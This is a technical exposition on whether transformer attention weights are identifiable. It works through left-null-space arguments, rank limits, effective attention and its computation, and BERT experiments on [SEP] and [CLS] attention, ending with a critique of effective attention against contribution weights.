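The general argument uses the rank of T, which is the number of rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. T is the product E W_V H, and a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. E has d_s rows and W_V has d_v columns, so

rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v)

Even after the output projection, the value vectors vary in at most 64 independent directions.

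Now let x be a row of d_s numbers, some of them possibly negative, for which x T = 0. Adding x to a row a of the attention matrix leaves the output at that position as it was, because (a + x) T = a T. All such rows x make up the left null space of T. Its dimension, the number of independent directions in which x can vary, is d_s minus the rank of T. With the limit on the rank, this gives

dimension of the left null space ≥ d_s − d_v, if d_s > d_v

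Naim and Asher (2024) restate the argument as an equivalence in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. If the weights can be any numbers, the output determines them uniquely if and only if the left null space contains only the zero vector.

Attention weights must sum to one, so a + x is a valid row only if the entries of x sum to zero. Brunner and colleagues include this linear constraint by adding a column of ones to T. The enlarged matrix has a rank of at most d_v + 1, so at least d_s − d_v − 1 dimensions remain for x.

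The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so each can fall a little before it reaches zero. If some entries of x are negative, a + λx has no negative weights as long as the positive factor λ is no larger than the smallest ratio a_j / |x_j| among those entries. In the example, x = (1, 1, −2) lowers only the third weight, so λ can be at most 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). In the opposite direction, (−1, −1, 2), the second weight reaches zero first, at λ = 0.3, which gives (0.2, 0, 0.8). In each direction, any positive λ below the limit also gives a valid row.

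All of these rows give the same head output, so the network's final output is the same too. One can also choose a different x for each position in the text.

### How much freedom the weights have

For a BERT-base head, where d_v = 64, the formulas give the following dimensions if T has the highest rank it can have.

| Tokens in the text | Left null space of T | With weights that sum to one |
|---|---|---|
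| 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 63 |
| 512 | 448 | 447 |

A row of 128 weights that sum to one can vary in 127 independent directions, and about half of them have no effect on the output. At 512 tokens, the longest input BERT accepts, 447 of the 511 directions have no effect.

These are minimum values, because a lower rank makes the left null space larger. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, measured the rank in a small encoder they had trained to classify film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB). The rank rose with the length of the review until it reached 64 and then stayed there, as the formula predicts for full rank. But full rank is not guaranteed for every head and text. If two tokens in a ten-word sentence have the same value vector, weight can move from one to the other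 without changing the head's output.

A dimension also doesn't measure how different the alternative weights can be. If the weights in the example, where the values are 1, −1 and 0, are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the third weight can vary only between 0 and 0.03, because no weight can fall below zero. Brunner and colleagues note that a row with nearly all its weight on one token may leave very little room for alternatives, and in the extreme case none. The row (1, 0, 0) has no alternative, because no other mixture of the three values reaches 1. But some concentrated rows have very different alternatives. Putting all the weight on the third token gives an output of 0, and so does splitting it evenly between the other two.

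The same distinction applies to the many rows in BERT that give most of their weight to [SEP], and a heat map doesn't show which case a row falls under. If the value vector of [SEP] lies at the edge of the cloud of value vectors, its weight can vary only slightly without changing the output. If it lies in the middle, a mixture of other tokens could replace [SEP] and give the same output.

### Whether queries and keys could produce the alternatives

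Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the proof covers only the averaging of value vectors, not how queries and keys produce the weights. Brunner and colleagues' alternative weights are valid inputs to the averaging step, but there may be no queries and keys that produce them.

A head's dimension, d_k, limits which attention weights it can produce. The scores before the softmax are dot products of vectors with d_k numbers each (64 in BERT-base), so the table of scores has a rank of at most d_k. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a single text, a head with suitable query and key matrices can produce any attention matrix with positive weights if d_k is at least the number of tokens and the token vectors are linearly independent. A smaller head cannot produce some of these matrices. The paper gives the example of a one-dimensional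 head and two tokens, with the vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the learned matrices are, so both its scores are 0 and both its attention weights are 1/2.

Bhardwaj and colleagues first apply the rank limit to a head without a softmax, which would use the scores directly as weights. The weights still aren't unique under this limit. One can choose shifts from the left null space for 64 linearly independent rows of the weight matrix. Every other row is a linear combination of those 64, and its shift is the same combination of their shifts. The new matrix gives the same output, and its rank is still at most 64.

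The softmax makes the problem harder. To recover scores from an attention matrix, one takes the logarithm of every weight and may then add any constant to each row, since this does not change the softmax's output. Taking logarithms usually raises the rank. For an arbitrary alternative attention matrix, the lowest rank achievable by choosing these constants may be as high as d_s − 1, which exceeds 64 when the text has more than 65 tokens.

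To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each review. They formed each row as a random combination of null-space directions, scaled to keep the weights valid. Every alternative required a score matrix of too high a rank for 64-dimensional queries and keys to produce.

The result shows that a head's queries and keys can't produce a typical alternative, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. Matrices that satisfy the rank limit are so rare among the candidates that a random search would miss them even if there were infinitely many. The three-token head has an alternative that satisfies the limit. Its values are again 1, −1 and 0, and its queries and keys are single numbers. In the original version, the keys are 2, 1 and 0 and the queries are ln 2, −ln 2 and 0. In the alternative, the keys are 1, 0 and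 1 and the queries are ln 3, ln(2/3) and 0.

| Position | Original weights | Alternative weights | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 | 2/7 |
| 2 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 | −1/7 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |

Both tables of scores have rank 1, the maximum for this head, and both give the same output at every position. But in the row for position 1, the third token's weight changes from the smallest to tied for the largest.

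The same construction should work at BERT's size. After a slight change to the keys, one can solve for a new query at each position that restores the old output. Each position gives 64 equations with 64 unknowns, which normally have a solution close to the old query. For a text of 128 tokens, the queries and keys contain 2 × 128 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Of these, 4,160 are redundant, because a matching change to the queries can undo a rotation or stretching of all the keys, and adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the softmax output. Keeping the output fixed imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 conditions on the remaining 12,224 numbers, which leaves 4,032 directions of free variation. If the weights didn't have to come from queries and keys, there would be 128 × 63 = 8,064, so the size of the keys halves the freedom at this length but doesn't remove it. These counts assume that the conditions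 are independent, and they cover only small changes to the original weights.

The count also supports part of what Bhardwaj and colleagues propose, which is that attention weights become more identifiable as the key vectors become smaller. With keys of 32 dimensions and values of 64, the same calculation gives 7,136 usable numbers and 8,192 conditions, so there would normally be no alternative close to the original weights. BERT's keys have 64 dimensions, which is too many for this to happen.

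The limit on rank also rules out fewer attention patterns if approximations count. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, prove that a head with fixed query and key matrices can approximate any sparse attention pattern, given the right input vectors, and that the required head dimension grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The theorem is of limited use for BERT, though. With one non-zero weight per row, 128 tokens, and stray weights below a tenth of the main one, their formula requires more than 3,000 dimensions. The theorem also lets the inputs vary, which would change the value vectors too.

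### Encoders designed for unique weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using smaller keys and giving the value vectors at least as many numbers as the longest text has tokens, so that the left null space can be empty. Their usual encoder has one layer, 8 heads and token vectors of 512 numbers, and each head has value vectors of 64 numbers. The redesigned encoder gives each head value vectors of 512 numbers and adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them.

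After training on IMDB, the redesigned encoder had an empty left null space for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, though in principle the limit could have been 512. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of words that occur together, which makes one token's vector more likely to be a combination of others as the text gets longer.

Both encoders were trained from scratch on ten classification datasets, with keys of 1 to 256 dimensions. The table shows the percentage accuracy on five of the datasets.

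| Dataset | Usual encoder, key size 1 | Usual encoder, key size 64 | Redesigned encoder, key size 1 | Redesigned encoder, key size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.4 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 64.3 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| SNLI (entailment between sentences) | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 91.3 | 85.7 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
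| Yahoo (question topics) | 69.5 | 61.6 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

With 64-dimensional keys, the redesigned encoder is more accurate on all ten datasets. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that greater identifiability doesn't reduce performance, but they note that the longer value vectors add parameters, which may explain the higher accuracy.

The usual encoder does better with keys of one number than with keys of 64 on all ten datasets. A one-number key can express very little about which tokens belong together, so these tasks probably don't depend much on precise attention and are a weak test of how much a more restricted head would reduce performance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that harder tasks may need larger keys, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results for BERT-large suggest the same. With the number of parameters held constant, 8 heads of 128 dimensions scored 90.9 on SQuAD, a question-answering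 dataset, and 85.0 on MNLI, while 32 heads of 32 dimensions scored 90.5 and 84.4. These differences are small, and the comparison changes the number of heads as well as their size.

### Why uniqueness matters if the weights are known

Identifiability is a concept from statistics, where researchers have to estimate a model's unknown parameters. Brunner and colleagues illustrate it with the equation y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂, where a single observation of y, x₁ and x₂ can't determine both coefficients. But the network computes its attention weights, and a researcher can read them directly from its memory, so it isn't obvious why it should matter that the output alone doesn't determine them.

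Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace, who had found alternative weights that barely changed the predictions of recurrent networks with an attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights are "not a primitive", because a component trained together with the rest of the network computes them, and replacing them by hand cuts that connection. They add that other possible weights don't make the actual ones irrelevant, since attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one. They weren't surprised that alternatives exist when a classifier reduces an IMDB review, 179 tokens on average, to a single number. Brunner and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on that reduction, because their alternative weights preserve every number in the head's output. But the objection applies to their alternatives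 as well, because the trained network computes only one attention matrix for a given text.

Two theoretical results strengthen the objection by considering all possible inputs instead of one. They indicate that a network's rule for assigning attention can be unique even if the weights for a single text are not. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) shows that, for the class of deep attention networks it studies, the network's complete input-output function determines its score matrices, except in special cases. These matrices are the learned combinations of query and key matrices that turn token vectors into scores. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that heads with different score matrices are linearly independent as functions, so they can't cancel or replace one another on every input. Changing a head's query and key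 matrices to produce different weights for one text would therefore normally change the outputs for other texts.

An observed weight also has a definite meaning. If the value vector of token j changes while the weights stay fixed, the output at position i changes by A_ij times that change. Suppose the third token in the first example had the value 1 instead of 0. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would then give 0.4, (0.6, 0.4, 0) would give 0.2, and (0.2, 0, 0.8) would give 1, whereas all three give 0.2 with the original value.

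The best reply to the objection is that people usually read an attention map as a claim about effects, and an accurate record of the weights is not enough to support that claim. Under Naim and Asher's counterfactual definition, a property of the input or the network faithfully explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. An explanation that cites attention weights therefore implies that different weights would have changed the prediction. This is false in the three-token head, where the third token's weight can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing anything after the head.

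Naim and Asher accept that some variation in attention weights is harmless. A film review may contain several passages that would each justify a favourable verdict, so it may not matter which receives the most attention. This kind of variation is harmless because the text is redundant, but moving attention from one passage to another would normally still change the vector that the head passes on. A shift within the left null space leaves that vector unchanged, so it cannot affect any later layer or any other task that uses the same output.

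Although different attention weights can give the same output, the weights are still meaningful because most changes to them affect it. Suppose the third weight in the example rises to 0.8 and the other two shrink in proportion, to 0.125 and 0.075. The output then falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The effect of raising the third weight to 0.8 has no single answer, since it depends on which tokens give up the weight. A question about the first weight minus the second does have one, because any change in that difference changes the output. For 128 tokens, a head's output and the rule that the weights sum to one together determine at most 65 independent combinations of the weights, but 128 would be needed to determine every weight. Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention to isolate the part of the weights that affects the output.

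## Effective attention and what it changes in the picture of BERT

Effective attention is what remains of a head's attention weights after one subtracts the part that the value vectors cancel to zero. Brunner and colleagues split each row of the attention matrix A into a part that lies in the left null space of T and a part perpendicular to that space:

A = A∥ + A⊥, where A∥ T = 0

The head's output A T therefore equals A⊥ T, and A⊥ is effective attention. "Perpendicular" means that each row of A⊥ has a dot product of zero with every row in the left null space. Only one split meets this condition, so every attention matrix has exactly one effective version.

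In the earlier example, the three tokens have the values 1, −1 and 0, and the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give an output of 0.2. For this head, a row lies in the left null space if its first two entries are equal, whatever the third is, because their contributions to the output cancel. The part of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in that space is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and subtracting it leaves the effective attention, (0.1, −0.1, 0). The output is still 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. The alternative weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) have the same effective attention.

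The third token's effective weight is now zero, and the second token's is negative. The head still computes its output with the second token's standard weight of 0.3, so it doesn't subtract that token's value vector. Of all the weights that would produce the same output, the effective weights have the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.02 here, compared with 0.38 for the standard weights.

Effective weights don't have to sum to one either, and in the example they sum to zero. Brunner and colleagues considered a version that keeps the sum at one by removing only the null-space rows whose entries sum to zero. They decided against it because T alone determines which part of the weights affects the output, and they suggest the signs of the effective weights may be informative. Naim and Asher prefer the version with a fixed sum, which they call efficient attention, partly because negative weights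 are hard to interpret.

### Computing effective attention

Sun and Marasović published the algorithm in full. It works on a head's value matrix V = E W_V instead of on T. V has one row of 64 numbers per token, and it has the same left null space as T as long as the output projection H doesn't merge any of the 64 directions.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition V = U Σ Wᵀ. U is a square matrix with d_s columns, which all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Σ contains the singular values, which measure how far the value vectors extend in each direction.
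2. Take the columns u₁, …, u_k of U that have a singular value of zero. Together they span the left null space.
3. Project each attention row a onto these columns by computing Σ_j (a · u_j) u_j.
4. Subtract the projection from a.

In the example, the two null directions are u₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). Their dot products with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 0.8/√2 and 0.2, so the projection is (0.4, 0.4, 0) + (0, 0, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is the part subtracted above.

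Three details matter when implementing the algorithm. Sun and Marasović call the null directions rows of U, but in their notation these are columns. A value matrix for 128 tokens has only 64 singular values, so 64 columns of U have no singular value. These columns also belong to the null space, but the compact decomposition that many programs offer leaves them out. Because of rounding errors, computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so an implementation needs a threshold below which they count as zero.

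The same result has a shorter form:

A⊥ = A T T⁺

T⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of T, which generalises the inverse to matrices that don't have one. Multiplying a head output by T⁺ gives the smallest row of weights that produces that output. In the example, T⁺ is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so an output of 0.2 gives the row (0.1, −0.1, 0).

The formula also shows why effective attention is identifiable. The standard weights enter it only through the head's output A T, so two attention matrices with the same output have the same effective attention. The converse also holds, because A⊥ T reproduces the output.

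*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) uses the same calculation for a different purpose. Its method, DEX, changes a head's output with a learned matrix but leaves its softmax weights alone, so a heat map of those weights can be misleading. Multiplying the changed output by the pseudo-inverse of V gives weights that would produce it, at least approximately, from the original value vectors. The paper calls these weights "effective attention scores". They equal Brunner and colleagues' effective attention when the output is unchanged.

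### Why the difference grows with the length of the text

Because the left null space grows with the length of the text, effective attention differs more from standard attention in longer texts. Neither Brunner and colleagues nor Sun and Marasović calculate how much weight a token keeps, but one can derive an average from the matrix P = T T⁺. This matrix is a projector: multiplying a row by P removes its null-space part, and multiplying by P again changes nothing. The effective weight from position i to token j is

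A⊥_ij = A_ij P_jj + Σ_{k≠j} A_ik P_kj

The diagonal entry P_jj, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its own weight that token j keeps. The other entries in column j determine how much token j gains or loses through the weights on other tokens. In the example, P is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Token 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

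The first token keeps half of its 0.5, or 0.25, and loses 0.15 because of the 0.3 on the second token, which leaves 0.1.

Statisticians call the diagonal entries of such a matrix leverages. According to *Generalized Leverage Scores* (2022), the diagonal of any projector sums to the dimension of the space it projects onto. For P, this dimension is the rank of T, and *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) likewise gives the rank as the sum of the leverages. The average diagonal entry is therefore

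rank(T) / d_s

For a BERT-base head with the full rank of 64, the average is 64/128 = 0.5 for a text of 128 tokens and 64/512 = 0.125 for one of 512, the longest input BERT accepts. At that length, a token keeps on average an eighth of its own weight.

The off-diagonal entries determine where the change appears on a heat map. For any projector of this kind, the squares of the entries in row j sum to P_jj. With a diagonal entry of 0.5 and 128 tokens, the squares of the other 127 entries sum to 0.25, so a typical entry is about 0.04 in size, positive or negative. A standard weight of 0.6 on one token then becomes 0.3 on that token and about 0.03, positive or negative, on each of the others, so sharp columns become paler and the background becomes less even.

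The formula also limits every effective weight to between −0.5 and 1. Each effective weight is an average of the entries in one column of P, weighted by the standard attention weights. The diagonal entry in that column is at most 1, and the others lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Sun and Marasović are therefore right that effective weights can be negative, but wrong that they can be larger than 1.

The share of its weight that an individual token keeps can be far from the average. A token keeps all its weight if its value vector isn't a combination of the others, and none if its value vector is zero. Tokens with relatively short value vectors tend to keep little. This matters for [SEP] because Kobayashi and colleagues found that its large weights coincide with short value vectors in almost all of BERT's heads.

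For texts of up to 64 tokens, P normally leaves every row unchanged, so effective attention is the same as standard attention and results from short single sentences don't change. This applies, for example, to the FrameNet sentences of Kovaleva and colleagues, and probably to most of the newspaper sentences in which Clark and colleagues found heads that match grammatical relations, if BERT read them one at a time. The averages that Clark and colleagues computed over Wikipedia segments may change, because most of those segments are 128 tokens long.

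### The missing [SEP] peak

Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for the same Wikipedia segments, using the pretrained uncased BERT-base. The Pearson correlation between standard and effective attention was 1 for texts with fewer than 64 tokens and fell as the texts grew longer. Kobayashi and colleagues also found the two identical for short inputs.

The dimensions alone would produce a fall of this kind. If a row has all its weight on one token, the cosine similarity between its standard and effective versions is the square root of that token's diagonal entry in P. For an average entry, this is 0.71 at 128 tokens and 0.35 at 512. Pearson correlation differs only because it subtracts the mean, which is small in such a row. Because the calculation uses nothing that BERT has learned, an untrained network with the same dimensions should show a similar decline. The correlation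 shows that much of standard attention doesn't affect the output, but not which patterns this applies to.

Brunner and colleagues averaged the standard and effective attention weights that each head gives to [CLS], to [SEP], and to full stops and commas. The standard averages follow the pattern that Clark and colleagues described. With effective attention, the [SEP] peak in the middle layers and the sharp punctuation peak between layers 10 and 12 disappear. Full stops and commas generally receive more effective attention than [CLS] or [SEP], and the pattern is more consistent across layers.

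Brunner and colleagues conclude that the [SEP] peak lies in the null-space part of the weights and is irrelevant to the output of the middle layers. When they recreated Clark and colleagues' plot of attention to [SEP], most of this attention was again in the null-space part.

These findings agree with Clark and colleagues' "no-op" explanation of attention to [SEP]. They used gradients to measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the attention weights to [SEP], whereas Brunner and colleagues showed algebraically that other weights, with almost none on [SEP], produce the same head output. The two arguments support each other because they don't depend on the same measurement. However, the new averages combine positive and negative weights, so a value near zero can also mean that larger weights of opposite sign have cancelled.

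Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 in detail, using a Wikipedia passage about "military brats", the children of military personnel. Its first sentence contains the claim that research "has consistently shown them to be better behaved", and a later clause contains the claim that teenagers' mobility "might make them less likely to attract attention". They plotted separate maps of the standard weights, the effective weights and the null-space part.

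The standard weights were mostly on [CLS], on [SEP] or near the diagonal. The effective weights were more even and somewhat less concentrated near the diagonal, and the columns at [CLS] and [SEP] disappeared. The null-space map contained all the weight on these two tokens, but it also had visible similarities with the effective map, so the split didn't neatly separate delimiter tokens from words.

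The largest off-diagonal effective weight linked "make" with the "them" of the first sentence, 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues find this interesting because the object of "make" is also "them", and they take both pronouns to refer to military brats. They think the weights on [CLS] and [SEP] had obscured the link.

The evidence for this interpretation is thin. The second "them" refers most directly to "teenagers", which in this passage means roughly the same group. The link also starts at the verb, not at the second pronoun, so it isn't a case of one mention attending to another. Brunner and colleagues warn against extrapolating too much from a single observation. The example does show, as they claim, that standard and effective attention can differ in important ways.

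### Effective attention in fine-tuned models

Following Brunner and colleagues' call for further research, Sun and Marasović asked whether effective attention generally disregards [SEP] and [CLS], and whether the weight moves to linguistically interesting words instead. They repeated the main experiments of Kovaleva and colleagues with both standard and effective attention.

They fine-tuned BERT-base on five English datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks:

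- RTE, where the model judges whether one text follows from another (about 2,500 training examples);
- MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases (3,700);
- QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (105,000);
- SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (67,000);
- STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are (7,000).

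Sun and Marasović left out two larger datasets because they had only one graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The maximum input length was 128 tokens. BERT used standard attention throughout its three rounds of training, and they replaced it with effective attention only at test time. Since A⊥ V equals A V, this replacement leaves every head's output, and therefore every prediction, the same apart from rounding, so the experiments compare two descriptions of the same network's behaviour.

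#### Fewer vertical stripes

In the first experiment, Sun and Marasović ran 1,000 randomly chosen test maps through the image classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained to sort attention maps into five visual classes. The table shows the percentage of maps in each class, with standard attention before the arrow and effective attention after it.

| Task | Vertical | Vertical and diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
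|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| STS-B | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

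The share of vertical maps falls on every task, from an average of 28% to 12%. Vertical stripes mostly mark special tokens, so the drop supports the view that effective attention gives these tokens less weight. On the four tasks with pairs of texts, the share of block maps rises from about 4% to between 25% and 36%.

Sun and Marasović argue that the rise in block and diagonal maps makes effective attention a better place to look for the linguistic features a model uses. This assumes that the block pattern, attention within each of two sentences, may be a sign of syntax or meaning. Kovaleva and colleagues were stricter and counted only heterogeneous maps as candidates for structure beyond adjacency and separators. By that standard, effective attention offers no improvement, since the average share of heterogeneous maps falls from 44% to 41%. On STS-B it falls by 11 points, although Sun and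 Marasović describe this class as not notably changed.

Some of the numbers are puzzling. The standard figures for QNLI match those for RTE in four of the five classes and add up to 100.3%, more than rounding can explain, so one row may contain a copying error. Over a third of the SST-2 maps count as block maps, even though SST-2 inputs are single sentences. The large change on MRPC is unexpected because Brunner and colleagues report that its development examples average 58 tokens, and below 65 tokens the two kinds of attention should normally be identical.

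Sun and Marasović also show one head's standard and effective attention maps for an RTE example about new antibiotics. The standard map has a strong column at [SEP]. In the effective map, every mention of "antibiotics" stands out. This noun is modified by "new" and is the object of "against". Like Brunner and colleagues' example with "make" and "them", this one illustrates a difference but doesn't show how common it is.

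#### What [CLS] attends to in the last layer

In the second experiment, Sun and Marasović examined the [CLS] row of the last layer, which collects information for the classification. For each head, they recorded the weight that [CLS] gives to nouns, verbs, pronouns, punctuation, [SEP] and itself, and averaged the results over the test set. If a text contained several tokens of one kind, they used the largest weight, and if BERT split a word into fragments, they used the weight on the first fragment.

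With standard attention, [SEP] was one of the two most prominent categories on every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it lost this position on every task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns gained prominence. Punctuation also lost weight. Effective attention therefore doesn't support the conclusion one might reach from the standard maps, that the [CLS] vector at the top of a fine-tuned BERT draws mainly on [SEP] and punctuation.

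The weight that [CLS] gives to itself hardly differed between standard and effective attention. To check whether this was peculiar to the [CLS] row, Sun and Marasović also measured the weight that all other tokens give to [CLS], in every layer and head. They again found no difference, though they did find one for [SEP]. They conclude that effective attention disregards [SEP] but not [CLS], contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested.

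Their explanation is that [SEP] is associated with pretraining and [CLS] only with fine-tuning. This can't be quite right, because Devlin and colleagues also used the final [CLS] vector for next sentence prediction during pretraining.

Kobayashi and colleagues' results make the disagreement harder to resolve. They found that in pretrained BERT, large weights on [CLS] coincide with short value vectors, as with [SEP]. Tokens with short value vectors tend to lose effective attention, so [CLS] should lose weight too, as it did in Brunner and colleagues' layer-4 head. Text length can't explain why Sun and Marasović found otherwise, because [SEP] lost weight in the same texts. Fine-tuning is a possible cause in the last layers but less likely in lower layers, where it changes attention less. Sun and Marasović note the conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues and suggest a more formal comparison of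 the two methods.

#### The effect of fine-tuning, layer by layer

The third experiment repeated Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison of attention maps before and after fine-tuning, once with standard and once with effective attention. The last two layers changed most in both cases.

Sun and Marasović expected this result because they reasoned that any change in standard attention due to fine-tuning should come from a change in effective attention. They regard the result as a check on the method. Their reasoning is incomplete, because fine-tuning can also change the null-space part of the weights by changing the attention scores or the value vectors that define the null space, so the two analyses could have given different answers.

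Standard and effective attention both change most in the last two layers. In the standard maps, the large weights on [SEP] could be hiding changes in the middle layers. But effective attention gives [SEP] much less weight and shows the same pattern, so [SEP] probably isn't the main reason for it.

#### Running time

Computing effective attention roughly doubles evaluation time, because each of BERT-base's 144 heads requires a singular value decomposition and further matrix multiplications for every input. In Sun and Marasović's evaluation, RTE took 58 seconds instead of 29, and QNLI took 21 minutes 5 seconds instead of 10 minutes 59 seconds. They recommend using only part of the test data if speed is a problem.

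Some of this computation is avoidable. For texts of more than 64 tokens, projecting each attention row onto the 64 columns of U with non-zero singular values gives the same result as subtracting its projection onto the other columns. At 512 tokens, this uses 64 columns instead of 448.

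## Whether effective attention is the right correction

Effective attention reproduces the head's output, but so do the standard weights and infinitely many other rows of weights. Effective attention is the row with the smallest sum of squares, and preferring that row is a convention. Brunner and colleagues therefore claim more than the algebra supports when they describe effective attention as "the part of the attention weights that actually affects the model output", as do Sun and Marasović, who recommend it for a similar reason.

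### Other ways to choose a row

For the head with values 1, −1 and 0 and an output of 0.2, effective attention is (0.1, −0.1, 0). The rows (0.2, 0, 0) and (0, −0.2, 0) give the same output, so they also differ from the standard weights only by a row that contributes nothing to the output. All three would tie at 0.2 if measured by the sum of their absolute values. Effective attention has the smallest sum of squares because that sum is lower when the same total is spread over several tokens.

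The result also depends on whether one minimises the weights or their contributions (weight times value) while keeping the output fixed. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 each, for an output of 2. Effective attention minimises the weights, which gives 0.2 and 0.6, so the second token has three times the weight of the first. Minimising the contributions gives 1 and 1, which correspond to weights of 1 and 1/3, so the first token has three times the weight of the second. Both pairs of weights produce the same output, so the output gives no reason to prefer either.

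A better argument for effective attention is that it gives a sensible estimate of the weights to an observer who has only a head's output and value vectors. The output determines only some combinations of the weights, such as the first weight minus the second in the three-token head. The first token's effective weight is half of that difference. In general, a token's effective weight is the combination determined by the output that comes closest to isolating that token's weight. Researchers who study BERT have the weights, so they need a different reason to use effective attention.

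### Two tokens with the same value vector

Suppose two tokens have the same value vector v, and a head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output is v, and it would still be v if the weights were swapped. Effective attention gives each token a weight of 0.5.

Effective attention is an improvement for studying what can affect the rest of the network. A heat map of the standard weights shows a strong concentration on the first token that has no effect on the output.

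Effective attention loses information needed for tracing sources. If a researcher sets the first token's value vector to zero and leaves the weights alone, the output falls to 0.1v, as the standard weights predict. The effective weights predict 0.5v. A small change in the first token's value vector reaches the output multiplied by the standard weight of 0.9, not the effective weight of 0.5. Neither set of weights predicts the effect of masking the first token before the softmax, because the second token then receives all the weight and the output is still v.

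Two rows of attention weights can produce the same output even when their contributions A_ij T_j differ. Effective attention is always the same for both rows because it depends only on the output and the value vectors. No measure that depends only on these can show how much each token contributed.

A recent measure keeps the contributions and gives up identifiability. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each token's contribution onto the direction of the head's output o_i:

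c_ij = (o_i · A_ij T_j) / ‖o_i‖²

These numbers sum to one, and a negative number means the token pushes against the direction of the output. For the two tokens with the same value vector, they are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the standard weights. The three-token head outputs 0.2 with both the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the weights (0.2, 0, 0.8), but the numbers are 2.5, −1.5 and 0 in the first case and 1, 0 and 0 in the second.

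Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure, contribution weights, on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used a version that compares each contribution with the combined output of all the heads in a layer. They ranked the tokens by their average score, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens better than standard attention or either of two versions of attention scaled by the length of the value vectors. In the main tests, they didn't remove tokens that act as attention sinks.

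The comparison didn't include effective attention. It would probably do badly wherever several tokens have similar value vectors, because zeroing a value vector removes exactly the contribution that the standard weight determines.

Similar value vectors may also explain Sun and Marasović's example about new antibiotics, in which effective attention highlights every mention of the word "antibiotics". Mentions of the same word are likely to have similar value vectors, and effective attention tends to spread weight over tokens with similar value vectors. We therefore can't tell from the effective attention map alone whether the head drew on all the mentions or mainly on one.

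### Length, rank threshold and value bias

Effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights that has no effect at all on the output, and keeps in full any part that has even a tiny effect. Suppose the two tokens have the value vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) instead of identical ones. The vectors are now linearly independent, so the left null space contains only the zero vector and the effective weights are the same as the standard weights, 0.9 and 0.1. Yet changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 would change the output by only 0.0004.

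This matters most for texts of up to 64 tokens, where effective attention normally makes no correction. The value vectors may still differ mainly in a few directions, in which case very different weights would give almost the same output. Agreement between the two kinds of attention on a short text is therefore not evidence that the exact weights matter.

Beyond that length, the average token keeps a smaller share of its own weight as the text gets longer. Effective weights can therefore differ between texts of different lengths even if the head distributes its attention in the same way.

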